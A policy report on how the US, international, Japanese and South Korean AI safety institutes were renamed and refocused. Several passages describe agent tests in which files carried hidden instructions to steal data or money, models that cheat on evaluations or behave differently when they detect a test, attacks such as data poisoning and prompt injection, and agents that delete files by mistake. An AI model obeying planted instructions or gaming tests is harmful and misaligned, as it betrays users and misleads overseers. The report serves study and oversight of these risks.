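The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but the centre either never stopped completely or started again. Congress had begun to ask in August why the centre no longer released reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, yet NIST's item on GLM-5.3 dates from the middle of that month at the earliest. The incident practices and the draft on uplift both use the centre's newest name, so they date from late September at the earliest. Comments on the draft are open until 22 February 2027, so it may well have appeared after the November story.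 It is unclear whether the centre still publishes findings on American models. The three recent assessments of named models that NIST lists all concern Chinese ones.

### "Super Intelligence" and the centre's third name

Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, traces the second change of name to Trump's speech at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, in which he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and the first won 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes. On 29 September, about a week after the speech, he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Six technology leaders, including senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, also signed the copy he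 posted online.

Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old terms. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, expected organisations to have to deal with both sets of terms, the new ones in new federal documents and the old ones in statutes, state laws and their own contracts.

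The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence, so federal policy still covers the same technologies. The legal definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, such as an email spam filter. The AI industry usually uses "superintelligence" much more narrowly, to mean a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. Trump gave Kratsios 60 days to propose a new legal definition for Congress.

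NIST began to comply at once. It last modified its general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order. It also posted a notice that it was updating its communications to include the new term, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, a 2 October alert from the law firm Wiley. By 12 October, Reuters was calling the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

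The centre therefore most likely took this name in the two weeks after the order, and the order was most likely what changed it. On the centre's page, NIST gives neither a date nor a legal basis for the name. But the order alone does not explain the exact wording. Replacing only the old term would have produced "Center for Super Intelligence Standards and Innovation". The new name also adds "advancing" and puts "innovation" before "standards", which keeps the abbreviation almost unchanged.

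The 2026 renaming hardly changed the centre's mandate, whereas the 2025 renaming had changed part of it. On the centre's page, NIST lists the same six tasks as Lutnick did in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI" and "NIST staff" in place of the names of particular NIST units. The US made the 2026 change for reasons that had nothing to do with the centre.

Use of the term "Super Intelligence" is uneven even within the US. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found in December that most officials were complying but that several departments used both terms. The State Department called its Pax Silica programme on AI supply chains an effort on "Super Intelligence" but wrote "AI" four times further down the same page. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted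 Lieu, a Democrat, predicted that Congress would not adopt Trump's term for AI in general. Abroad, South Korea refused to use it.

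## The international network drops "safety" from its name

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The change is the clearest case outside the UK and the US of an official body dropping the word "safety", but both countries belonged to the network and had proposed new names for it five months earlier.

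### The dispute in Vancouver

The network's directors discussed the name in July 2025, when they met in Vancouver alongside a machine learning conference. *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair* (Goo, 2025) reported that the US wanted to replace "Safety" with "Standards" and the UK wanted "Security", to match the new names of their own institutes. Japan, Singapore and South Korea argued for keeping the existing name. The members put off the decision until their next meeting, in San Diego.

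Goo's article, for the Korean outlet THE AI, is the main evidence of which countries objected. Kim Myung-joo, the head of the South Korean institute, confirmed part of the article in an interview with the regulatory news service MLex. He said that the members had discussed a new name but had not approved it because some of them were opposed (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). Goo also quotes Kim, so both reports may depend on one participant, whose own institute was among the objectors. Goo does not give the positions of Canada, Australia, France or the European Commission, which also attended. Kenya is not on the list of participants that the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published.

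In Vancouver, the members also elected a new chair, Oliver Ilott, then director of the British institute, to start in November. The US had held the position since the network's launch, but the seat had been empty since Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, resigned after President Trump took office. Both the US and the UK had by then dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes.

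### San Diego and the stated reasons

The US centre hosted the next meeting in early December, alongside another research conference. On 8 December, *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) cited a draft document that said the new name reflected a "re-focus" of the group's priorities. The British government confirmed the name change the next day.

The UK government said in its press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the network was renamed because its priorities were evolving and the science of measurement had to keep pace with the technology. It added that public trust was vital to the adoption of AI, which would bring innovation and jobs. Kyle had made much the same argument in February for renaming the British institute. The press release does not explain why "safety" no longer suited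 the network's work, and uses the word only in the old name.

Kim gave MLex a similar reason, saying that the network needed to realign its priorities with the rapid changes in AI since its creation a year earlier. He also confirmed an MLex report that the new name followed "UK-led calls" to abandon the old one (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*). Rapid progress in AI could explain why the members wanted to test different things, but it doesn't explain why they had to remove a word that three of them had defended in July.

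The UK took over as "Network Coordinator", a title the government used instead of "chair". By then Adam Beaumont was interim director of the British institute, so Ilott did not lead the network as the members had planned. The coordinator's main task for 2026 was to turn the members' discussions into detailed guidance on testing.

The US centre described the network differently. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the centre takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will continue to advocate for US interests. These aims follow the mandate Lutnick gave the centre in June 2025. The network's ten members had agreed on a name and a list of testing practices, but not on why they were cooperating. None of the US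 aims appears in the text they published jointly on the same day, 13 February 2026.

### What happened to the aims of 2024

The British government announced the new name without a new mission statement, and Canada's government website has the 2024 statement under the old name. The network's publications since the renaming are therefore the best guide to its current aims.

*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network's joint text of February 2026, published by UK AISI, lists eight points of agreement and five open questions. Members agreed, for example, that evaluators should define what they are testing for, describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the test, and state how uncertain the results are. The table compares this text with the network's founding documents.

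| Subject | November 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall purpose | Cooperation on AI safety | The science of evaluating AI, to support trust and adoption |
| Research | AI safety research in general | The science of evaluation |
| Testing methods | One of four areas of joint work | The main subject |
| Reducing risks | A common understanding of risks and "mitigations" | No agreed point on mitigation |
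| AI-generated content | One of three priority topics | Not listed |
| Languages and cultures | Recognised as important | One of the eight points of agreement |
| Countries at every stage of development | To share in the benefits of AI | Not listed |

The clearest change in substance is a weaker focus on risk. In 2024 the members agreed to establish a shared scientific basis for assessing the risks of advanced AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce listed six qualities the members wanted these assessments to have, including transparency and reproducibility. Both reappear in 2026 as qualities of a good evaluation, not specifically of a risk assessment. One of the open questions is now whether an evaluation should use a "risk model", a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. Participants pointed out that some tests, such as public benchmarks, do not measure risk at all.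 Leaving this question open is reasonable for a group interested in evaluation generally, but an AI safety institute exists to connect test results to possible harm.

AI-generated content may have disappeared from the network's agenda more gradually. Australia and Canada were still leading its research agenda on the subject in July 2025, after the UK and US had renamed their institutes. Members may also have continued the work separately.

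Some technical texts kept the word "safety" after the network dropped it from its name. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the new network name but describes the project, which took place before the renaming, as a test of "agentic safety" by AI Safety Institutes and other government offices. Australia's web pages about the joint tests of February and July 2025, which it updated in June 2026, also use the new name. A reader could easily conclude that the network had already changed its name when it ran the tests.

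### The joint tests before the change

The network had focused on measurement from the start. It ran three joint tests before the renaming, each mainly to help members learn how to test models together.

American, British and Singaporean experts led the network's first joint test in November 2024. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and tendency to invent information when answering from a limited set of material. The British institute was already testing models for dangerous capabilities, but the joint test covered none of these. The main lesson was that small differences in method could change the results.

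The second test, in February 2025, was more directly about safety. It examined whether models that seemed safe in English were also safe in other languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and the department lists every other network member except the US as a participant. The US is also missing from the list for the third test. It therefore appears to have begun withdrawing from joint testing months before it renamed its own institute, while it still formally chaired the network.

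The third test, published in July 2025, was the largest and covered AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The organisers gave two models simulated tools, such as one for reading files, and about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. In some tasks the user openly asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. In others the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money, and the agent passed if it ignored the instruction. In a third group the user was careless, for instance by asking the agent to post a file of tweets that included a password, and the agent passed if it left out the password or asked for clarification.

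The agents failed most of the time. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports pass rates of up to about 57 per cent for the larger model and 35 per cent for the smaller one, each in its best language. The best rates had been around 99 per cent in the earlier test, which used conversations instead of agents. The two tests used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. The organisers also had two other models grade the agents' behaviour. They disagreed with human reviewers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, and were too lenient in most languages.

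The UK led the part on cyber-attacks, in which three members ran two open models on hacking tasks and varied the test settings. Raising the limit on how much text an agent could process from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) led to almost no further successes. The agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have understated their abilities.

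### Guidance after the change

The network's main product since the renaming is a guide to testing. The members completed it for their July 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside organisations that test models on behalf of businesses and governments. It covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers.

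Much of the advice is about avoiding misleading scores. For example, testers often adjust their instructions to a model to find out what it can really do. If they do this on the same questions they use for the final score, they may fit their method to those questions and overestimate the model. The guide therefore recommends setting aside two to five questions for a first look, adjusting on roughly 70 to 80 per cent and scoring on the remaining 20 to 30 per cent. These shares are only a starting point, because the number of questions matters more than the percentage.

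The guide also covers models that cheat, for instance by finding the answers online, and models that behave differently when they detect signs of a test. The members treat the second problem as a threat to the validity of results, but it is also a safety problem, because a model might behave well only when it detects a test. The word "safety" appears in the guide only in the titles of other documents and in old names.

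The members' first common guidance leaves out several kinds of testing, including attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. This makes it much narrower than their earlier work. The British institute had been testing safeguards since at least 2024, and nine of the ten members had taken part in the joint exercise on agents. But there was a practical reason to begin with automated tests, which new evaluators will probably run first. The members planned to turn to agents next, and may cover the other kinds of testing later.

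The US had failed to get "standards" into the network's name, but it strongly influenced the network's first shared guidance. The members built the guide on existing advice, "most notably" a NIST draft on automated benchmarks. They also drew on British work on getting the best performance out of models and on Singapore's advice for testing applications.

Three members published separate papers on the open questions from February. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be open about an evaluation's purpose and methods but withhold dangerous details, such as test questions on biological weapons. France's institute recommended that evaluators with few resources first ask what decision a test would inform. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it. The Canadian and Singaporean institutes still had "Safety" in their names.

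### What the renaming counts as

CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a change in both "mandate and name", away from "a narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks". CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, is right that more than the name changed, but the old network's focus was not narrower. It also covered testing, along with risk assessment and AI-generated content, and the network's members wanted a common understanding of how to reduce risks as well as measure them.

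As a group, the network's members followed Britain and the US in dropping "safety". They made the decision after both countries had renamed their own institutes. The two governments had proposed the change, and Kim confirmed the report that Britain led the calls, which is stronger evidence than timing alone. But Britain and the US took part in what was a single decision, so it can't count as eight more governments following them. No member had to rename its institute, amend a law or move staff.

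The choice of words also suggests a compromise, since the members adopted neither Britain's "security" nor the US's "standards". "Measurement, evaluation and science" was a description all ten members could support, including the European Commission, whose AI Office is a regulator, and Kenya, which had joined without an institute. It also meant that Japan, Singapore and South Korea did not have to choose between the British and American labels. It is unclear whether this is why the three accepted the change. They may have thought a name was not worth a long dispute with the network's two most influential members, or the discussions in San Diego may have persuaded them.

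The new name may still affect some members more than others. The British institute has its own budget and research agenda, and it continued to study loss of control after the network was renamed. A smaller institute that relies on its partners' methods has more reason to follow the network's agenda, which in 2026 was mostly about how to test models' capabilities reliably.

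## Japan: a larger institute under the same name

Japan was one of the three members that defended the word "safety" in the network's name in July 2025. It accepted the new name that December but did not rename its own institute. When the Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop in October 2026, both still had "safety" in their names, as Akinai (2026) reported in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*. By then the Japanese government had begun enlarging its institute and giving it more security work.

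### Official tasks

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), dated 31 March, lists three roles for the institute: helping the government with research, evaluation methods and standards; collecting information from industry and universities; and working with foreign institutes towards an international consensus. The institute's overview of 1 July (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026) lists the same three roles, which differ little from those in its January overview (2026).

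The institute still has no regulatory powers, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Post Election Japan*. Its secretariat is in a government agency, the IPA. Twelve ministries and agencies take part in its work, including the National Police Agency, the Ministry of Defense and the National Security Secretariat, so the institute has the kind of formal ties that Kyle stressed in Munich.

Japan's definition of AI safety requires that safety and fairness be maintained to reduce physical, psychological and economic risks, that personal data stay private, that systems withstand attacks, and that people be able to verify how systems work. Safety therefore includes security as well as fairness, which covers much of what Britain excluded when it ruled out work on bias.

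### The plan to double the staff

In December 2025 the government drafted its first basic plan on AI, which called for the institute to "immediately" double its staff of roughly 30, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). On 19 December Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told two ministers to aim for 200 staff, on a par with Britain, and to take every precaution on AI security. The same day, a committee of her Liberal Democratic Party proposed 60 staff as a first step, with the British institute as the benchmark. The committee also wanted every ministry to lend officials, and the institute to be free to pay experts more than civil servants earn. The cabinet adopted the basic plan on 23 December.

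The government had already budgeted for a first expansion by then. It had set aside ¥8.8 billion in a supplementary budget for the 2025 financial year, about 23 times the previous year's ¥380 million. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates AI policy, gave the figures in draft slides on strengthening the institute, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026). The party's proposal urged the government to carry out this budget properly. At the exchange rates in the slides, ¥8.8 billion is nearly six times the American body's budget for 2024 and about two-thirds of what Britain planned to spend on its institute in 2025/26. But a supplementary budget is not permanent funding, and part of the money pays another research institute to study the safety of robots that work alongside people.

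Hiring was slower. At the end of March 2026 the institute still had about 30 staff, including part-timers. The Cabinet Office had been asking ministries since mid-February to lend it 13 officials, to arrive between April and July. On 21 May the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, still described the growth to about 60 staff as a plan, in a presentation on a project to build safety and security benchmarks (*JAI-Trust*, 2026). The institute's July overview gave no staff number. Japan had funded the expansion, but there is no sign that the staff had doubled by the summer, although the expansion was meant to happen "immediately" and more than five months had passed.

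The Cabinet Office's own timetable also falls short of Takaichi's instruction, with 60 staff planned for the financial year that ends in March 2027 and 100 by March 2029, half the number she asked for. The institute blames a shortage of AI specialists in Japan and abroad, and civil service limits on what it can offer. It also describes itself as a "virtual organization" that is slow to respond because its many partner bodies have different rules for handling information.

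### What Japan took from the comparison with Britain and the US

One slide in the Cabinet Office's presentation compares the Japanese institute with the "AI Security Institute" and the "Center for AI Standards and Innovation", using both bodies' new names and noting that the American one changed its name in June 2025. The officials used the comparison to argue that Japan's budget and staff were far smaller than those of the other two, and that Japan had to pool people, knowledge and money from government, industry and universities if it wanted to lead in making international rules.

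The numbers support only part of this argument.

| | Japan | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 31, including people with other posts | About 200 or more, of whom 90 are experts | About 30, in 2024 |
| Staff target | Not in the comparison | 300 | 80 |
| Budget | ¥380 million, supplementary budget for 2024 | £100 million at the start | $10 million for 2024 |

By these figures, the American body was no larger than the Japanese one. A week earlier, the Japanese institute had put the American staff at about 60, which would make it twice the size of Japan's but still far smaller than Britain's. The claim of an overwhelming gap in staff therefore depends on the comparison with Britain, which Takaichi, her party and Murakami all named as the model. The £100 million covers several years, while Japan's figure is for one year.

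In the presentation, Japanese officials used the British and American institutes as benchmarks for size and ability but kept their own institute's name. A reference slide at the back describes both renamings in some detail, under a heading about the new emphasis on "security" and "standards". The Cabinet Office noted that Britain had shifted its focus towards cyber-attacks, chemical attacks and crime, and that the US now stressed competitiveness and national security. The officials therefore knew what had changed, and they had an obvious opportunity to suggest a new name because they were rewriting the institute's mission in the same document.

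The Cabinet Office also criticised the institute for lacking the means to build evaluation tools or test models itself. The institute had released an open-source evaluation tool in September 2025, but the Cabinet Office pointed out that the institute had paid outside companies for such work and published the results under its own name. More seriously, the institute had done no national security or cybersecurity analysis of whether a model might malfunction on purpose, steer its users' opinions or contain a backdoor. Officials attributed this to a lack of staff and money.

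Lutnick gave the American centre the job of searching foreign models for backdoors, among other tasks, and the Cabinet Office mentioned this in its account of the US change, so some American influence on the list of gaps is plausible. The British influence is better documented, because Murakami wrote that her institute was trying to develop its own ability to evaluate AI, "like the UK AISI". But Britain had this ability before February 2025, so Japan was following the original British model more than the change to it.

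The officials also borrowed from countries that had kept the old name. They sorted foreign institutes into three types and wanted the best of each: the in-house testing of Britain and the US, the law and market rules of the EU and France, and the open-source tools and outside researchers used by Singapore, Canada and South Korea. In Japan's version, companies and public bodies would build safety benchmarks together, and the government would learn to run the tests.

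### Security work before the Mythos alarm

The institute was already working on security when Britain changed its institute's name. It held its first meeting of experts on AI security in February 2025 and three more by January 2026. Eleven IT industry groups joined from the second meeting onward. In March 2025 it published a survey of known attacks on AI systems, which supplemented its 2024 guide to red teaming (testing a system by attacking it). The British announcement in Munich is very unlikely to have prompted the survey, because it came only a few weeks earlier and a survey of the academic literature takes longer than that to prepare.

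Murakami's presentation illustrates eleven kinds of attack on AI. In data poisoning, for example, an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. In prompt injection, the attacker slips instructions into text the model reads, and in model extraction, the attacker copies the model by studying its answers. The British institute had mostly tested how people could use AI to attack others. Murakami treats the two as separate sides of the subject, and until 2026 her institute had published mainly on attacks against AI.

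The move towards the second began in December 2025. Takaichi's party wanted developers around the world to ask the institute to evaluate their most advanced models before release, and wanted the institute to build up its testing for cyber-attacks. On 29 October, the day after Japan's technology agreement with the US, the institute had signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic to share information on evaluation and develop tests. In its January plan for the new money, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), the industry ministry complained that the institute's safety and security functions were inadequate.

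The Cabinet Office turned these demands into a programme in its April slides. The institute would build an environment for testing whether people could misuse new models, starting with models from companies that had signed agreements with it. The tests would cover chemical and biological weapons, deepfakes and copyright infringement. The institute would also collect reports of AI incidents and share them with the cyber, defence and national security authorities. A new aim in its draft mission is to help deter events that threaten national security, such as AI-related harm to people's lives and property.

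The slides are dated 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials cannot have written the programme in response to it. They had held meetings on strengthening the institute since 18 February, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026). A more likely influence is a spying campaign in September 2025, which the slides describe. By Anthropic's account, a group backed by the Chinese government used the company's coding agent to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

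### The response to Mythos

Mythos made the work urgent. On 12 May Takaichi told her ministers to prepare cyber defences as soon as possible (Jiji Press, *Japan's Takaichi Urges Govt to Take Cybersecurity Measures*, 2026). Six days later, ministries adopted a package of measures for operators in 15 sectors, including telecommunications, finance and medicine (Jiji Press, *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure*). The package is called Project YATA-Shield (Sakamaki, *Japan issues cybersecurity measures in response to Mythos, frontier AI threats*, 2026).

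The health ministry confirmed the package's name and contents in *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*, a summary based on material from the National Cybersecurity Office. YATA stands for "Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI" and alludes to the Yata no Kagami, a sacred mirror. The government asked infrastructure operators and public bodies to fix known flaws faster, and software companies to use advanced AI to look for flaws before and after they release a product.

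"Technical support by AISI" is one of five measures for finding and repairing flaws, alongside closer work with foreign governments and large technology companies. The summary does not describe the support. The package gave the institute a supporting role in Japan's cyber defence, since the National Cybersecurity Office compiled the measures.

Japan also had to rely on foreign tests. The health ministry cited the British institute's evaluation of Mythos in a notice to infrastructure operators. Three days after the government adopted the package, Murakami said that such models needed to be tested in practice and that the British institute was already doing so. Mythos therefore strengthened the case for an expansion that Takaichi had ordered five months earlier.

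The government then revised its basic plan, six months after adopting it. The draft of 19 June gave the institute a larger role in evaluating advanced models, according to Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* (2026). The cabinet adopted the final version on 14 July, and Jiji Press's *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) linked the revision to Mythos. On 31 July a cybersecurity council led by the prime minister made YATA-Shield a priority for the year and listed a "fundamental strengthening" of the institute among its measures, as Shimizu and Ishikawa (2026) explain in *サイバーセキュリティ戦略本部、「重要インフラのサイバーセキュリティ対策のための統一基準」等を決定*.

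Japan gave some new security work to other bodies instead of turning the institute into a cyber defence body. In October the industry minister announced a team of ethical hackers to counter a wave of data leaks, according to Japan Today's *Japan to launch team of white-hat hackers to counter waves of cyberattacks*. He placed it in the IPA, the agency that houses the institute's secretariat.

### Added tasks and replaced tasks

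The Cabinet Office said the ¥8.8 billion was meant to provide the ability to analyse AI in terms of security as well as safety. The institute's programme fits that description, and the new tasks in each area extend the old ones.

| Area | Work up to March 2026 | Additions planned in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guides and benchmarks | General guides to evaluation and red teaming | Versions for AI agents, robots and particular industries |
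| Attacks on AI systems | Survey of known attacks, expert meetings | Incident reports shared with security agencies |
| Misuse of AI | No tests for national security or cybersecurity | Tests of advanced models, technical support for YATA-Shield |
| Bias and personal rights | Fairness as part of the definition of safety | Help with government inquiries into discrimination, deepfakes and similar harms |
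| Standards | Advice on international standards | Proposals for Japanese-led standards, work on certification |

The fourth row shows the clearest difference from Britain. Japan's AI law allows the government to investigate cases in which AI violates people's rights, and the Cabinet Office wants the institute to provide technical help. Its examples include discrimination in education and hiring caused by biased AI. Kyle had assigned work on bias to other programmes, whereas Japan was giving its institute more of it.

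Japan looks closer to the US on innovation. Under the draft mission, the institute would help spread good AI products and strengthen Japanese industry through international standards, to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. But Japan's parliament passed the AI law, which is meant to promote innovation while addressing risks, in May 2025, before Lutnick renamed the American institute. The Cabinet Office's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan (2026) still presents "Trustworthy AI" as the country's competitive edge. Japan was pursuing safety as a way to sell AI, so it had a commercial reason to keep "safety" in the institute's name.

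New tasks can still displace old ones if the staff does not grow. In March the institute had six teams, including one for security, and by July it had three: strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. Security had become a larger part of the formal structure, though the institute did not say how many people worked in each team. The Cabinet Office's request for 13 officials gives some idea of its priorities. It included three for AI security and national security, and five for data quality, certification, and safety guidelines in fields such as health care, robotics, finance and education.

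## South Korea: the safety name kept while security policy grows

South Korea, like Japan, argued in July 2025 for keeping "safety" in the network's name, and its own institute's name still included the word in November 2026. A Korean minister could not have dropped the word as easily as Kyle or Lutnick did, because the institute's name is in an act of parliament. Meanwhile, the government expanded its AI security policy, mostly through bodies other than the institute.

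### The institute in the AI Basic Act

The institute opened on 27 November 2024. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month later and the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*. Kyle announced the British change just over three weeks after the promulgation. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* points out that the Act gave a legal basis to an institute that was already operating.

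Under Article 12, the institute should protect people's lives, bodies and property from the risks of AI and maintain the basis for public trust. *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), an English summary on the Vietnamese Ministry of Justice's Electronic Portal, lists six tasks: analysing risks, doing policy research, studying ways of evaluating safety, researching safety technology and standards, cooperating with other countries, and helping to make AI systems safe. The list mentions neither security nor bias, but it is broad enough that a director could spend most of the budget on hacking tests or on the effects of chatbots on children.

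The Act protects the institute's name better than the institute itself. The science minister "may establish" the institute and the government "may" fund it, so a hostile minister could presumably let it shrink without anyone's approval. Removing "safety" from Article 12 would require a vote in parliament.

The National Assembly has amended the AI Basic Act at least twice. Shortly before the Act took effect, and eleven months after the UK announced its institute's new name, the Assembly renamed the National AI Committee the National AI Strategy Committee, Digital Today reported. It did not rename the AI Safety Institute, which still has that name in Article 12 of the Ministry of Science and ICT's English version of the amended text, while Article 7 uses the committee's new name. In October 2026 the Assembly passed another amendment, on training data, according to the news agency Newspim.

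South Korea had other opportunities to rename the institute. The science ministry opened an early review of the Act to industry, academics and civil society, according to MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*. Ahn Se-jun's *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (2026) surveys the nine amendments that members of the Assembly proposed between 22 June and 3 August 2026. None of the bills it describes would rename the institute. One would let the state designate and manage models that might seriously endanger national security or public safety, and another would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, proposed changing only the institute's tasks in Article 12, so that it could evaluate AI systems after companies have deployed them.

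Having the institute's name in law made it slightly harder to change, but there is no sign that anyone tried. The rest of the Act may better explain why the name stayed. Article 30 covers certification of "AI safety and trustworthiness", and Article 32 requires companies to ensure the safety of systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Companies must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and report to the ministry, which can investigate and impose fines of up to 30 million won (about $21,000). In January 2026 officials described these duties for the most advanced AI as a world first, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The government had just promoted its safety law in those terms, so it had little reason to remove "safety" from the name of the institute that would help with the assessments.

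### The director's two interviews

Kim Myung-joo, the institute's director, emphasised different dangers in two interviews 13 months apart. In October 2025 he told MLex that the leading safety institutes were moving away from hypothetical threats posed by foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, and towards security risks such as malicious use (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). He was describing a worldwide trend, so his remark is weak evidence about his own institute. He planned to use a sharply larger budget in 2026 to expand the Korean institute's testing and to work more closely with groups such as the American company Scale AI.

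The institute's director spoke to ZDNet Korea on 19 November 2026, a week before the institute's second anniversary. In the interview, published as *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (Kim Dong-won, 2026), he talked mostly about AI agents that cause unintended harm. An agent may delete a file or spend money by mistake, and a task that one person gives to an agent may harm someone who has never used AI. He wanted people to approve any action that is hard to undo, and a second AI to monitor the agent. He also wanted companies to keep logs, so that investigators could tell whether the user's instruction or the model's own judgement had caused an accident.

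An agent that wipes the wrong folder is a safety problem under the definition Lin and colleagues proposed, which separates safety from security by intent. The problem differs from "malicious use" and resembles the "unintended issues of control" in the Bletchley Declaration, although on a much smaller scale than most people at Bletchley had in mind.

Kim was still interested in misuse, however, and presented accidental harm as an addition to it. In September he had given a talk on AI safety that Yeon Ji-an (2026) reported under the headline *"몇 명 죽어야 뉴스 나올까" 범죄 악용… 'AI의 그늘' 경계할때[AI월드 2026]*, which refers to criminal misuse. His view of the field seems to have widened between the interviews, most likely because companies had begun to sell agents that act on their own. The British institute became more concerned about agents over the same period, but each institute could have noticed them without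 copying the other.

The second interview also contains plans unlike any from Kyle or Lutnick. The institute intends to open a website for the public to report harm from AI, as early as the beginning of 2027. Staff would give people information or refer them to the responsible agency. On 12 November the institute and the science ministry had also started a group of 80 volunteers who report errors and dangers. The institute checks their reports, uses them in its research and passes them on to the companies concerned. One of Kim's examples was cheating in the national university entrance exam, held on the day of the interview. Candidates might wear AI glasses that supervisors can't tell from ordinary ones, and take places from honest candidates.

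### Tests and partners

Kim saw the ability to test AI before release as the institute's main achievement. The table lists the work he mentioned, along with the agreement the institute signed with OpenAI.

| Partner | Work done or agreed |
|---|---|
| State project to develop Korean foundation models | Safety evaluation |
| Kakao, a Korean internet company | Part in an evaluation before Kakao used AI |
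| National Assembly | Part in an evaluation before the Assembly used AI |
| A research body in Singapore | Joint research on evaluating the safety of agents |
| OpenAI | Exchange of evaluation methods and benchmarks, agreed in June 2026 |

The evaluations were all for Korean organisations. Kim said he still had to solve the problem of access to foreign models, since developers do not invite the institute in just because it wants to test them. He wanted to gain access through diplomacy, new rules and improvements in the institute's skills. The institute cannot license a model or stop its release. It supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide what to do with it.

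Kim said this five months after signing the OpenAI agreement, so the agreement had evidently not settled the matter. Park Jong-jin (2026) reported in *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU* that the two sides would share what they knew about evaluating AI in high-risk fields and exchange technical information for tests that reflect the Korean language and society. It was OpenAI's fourth agreement with a national institute, after those with the US, the UK and Japan.

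Park's headline uses both Korean words that a renaming would involve. It describes the agreement as cooperation on "safety" ("anjeon") that follows OpenAI's earlier cooperation with South Korea on "security" ("boan"). This newspaper, at least, used the two words for separate kinds of work and described the institute's part as safety.

Park also expected the agreement to help the government apply the AI Basic Act. The Act's extra duties for frontier AI begin at 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in training, a figure that officials can hardly check without the developer's help. Park calls these transparency duties, but the Act applies the computing threshold to the safety duties in Article 32. In June 2026, five months after these safety duties took effect, no model was subject to them.

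Kim's plans for testing include a good deal of security. His main example of how evaluation has to change was cyber-attacks. Testers used to give a model separate security puzzles, but now they need to see whether it can find a weakness, get into a system and reach its target without help. Such tests take longer and need more computing power. The institute has asked the government for a testing facility that Korean companies could share, cut off from outside networks so that a misbehaving agent could not damage other systems.

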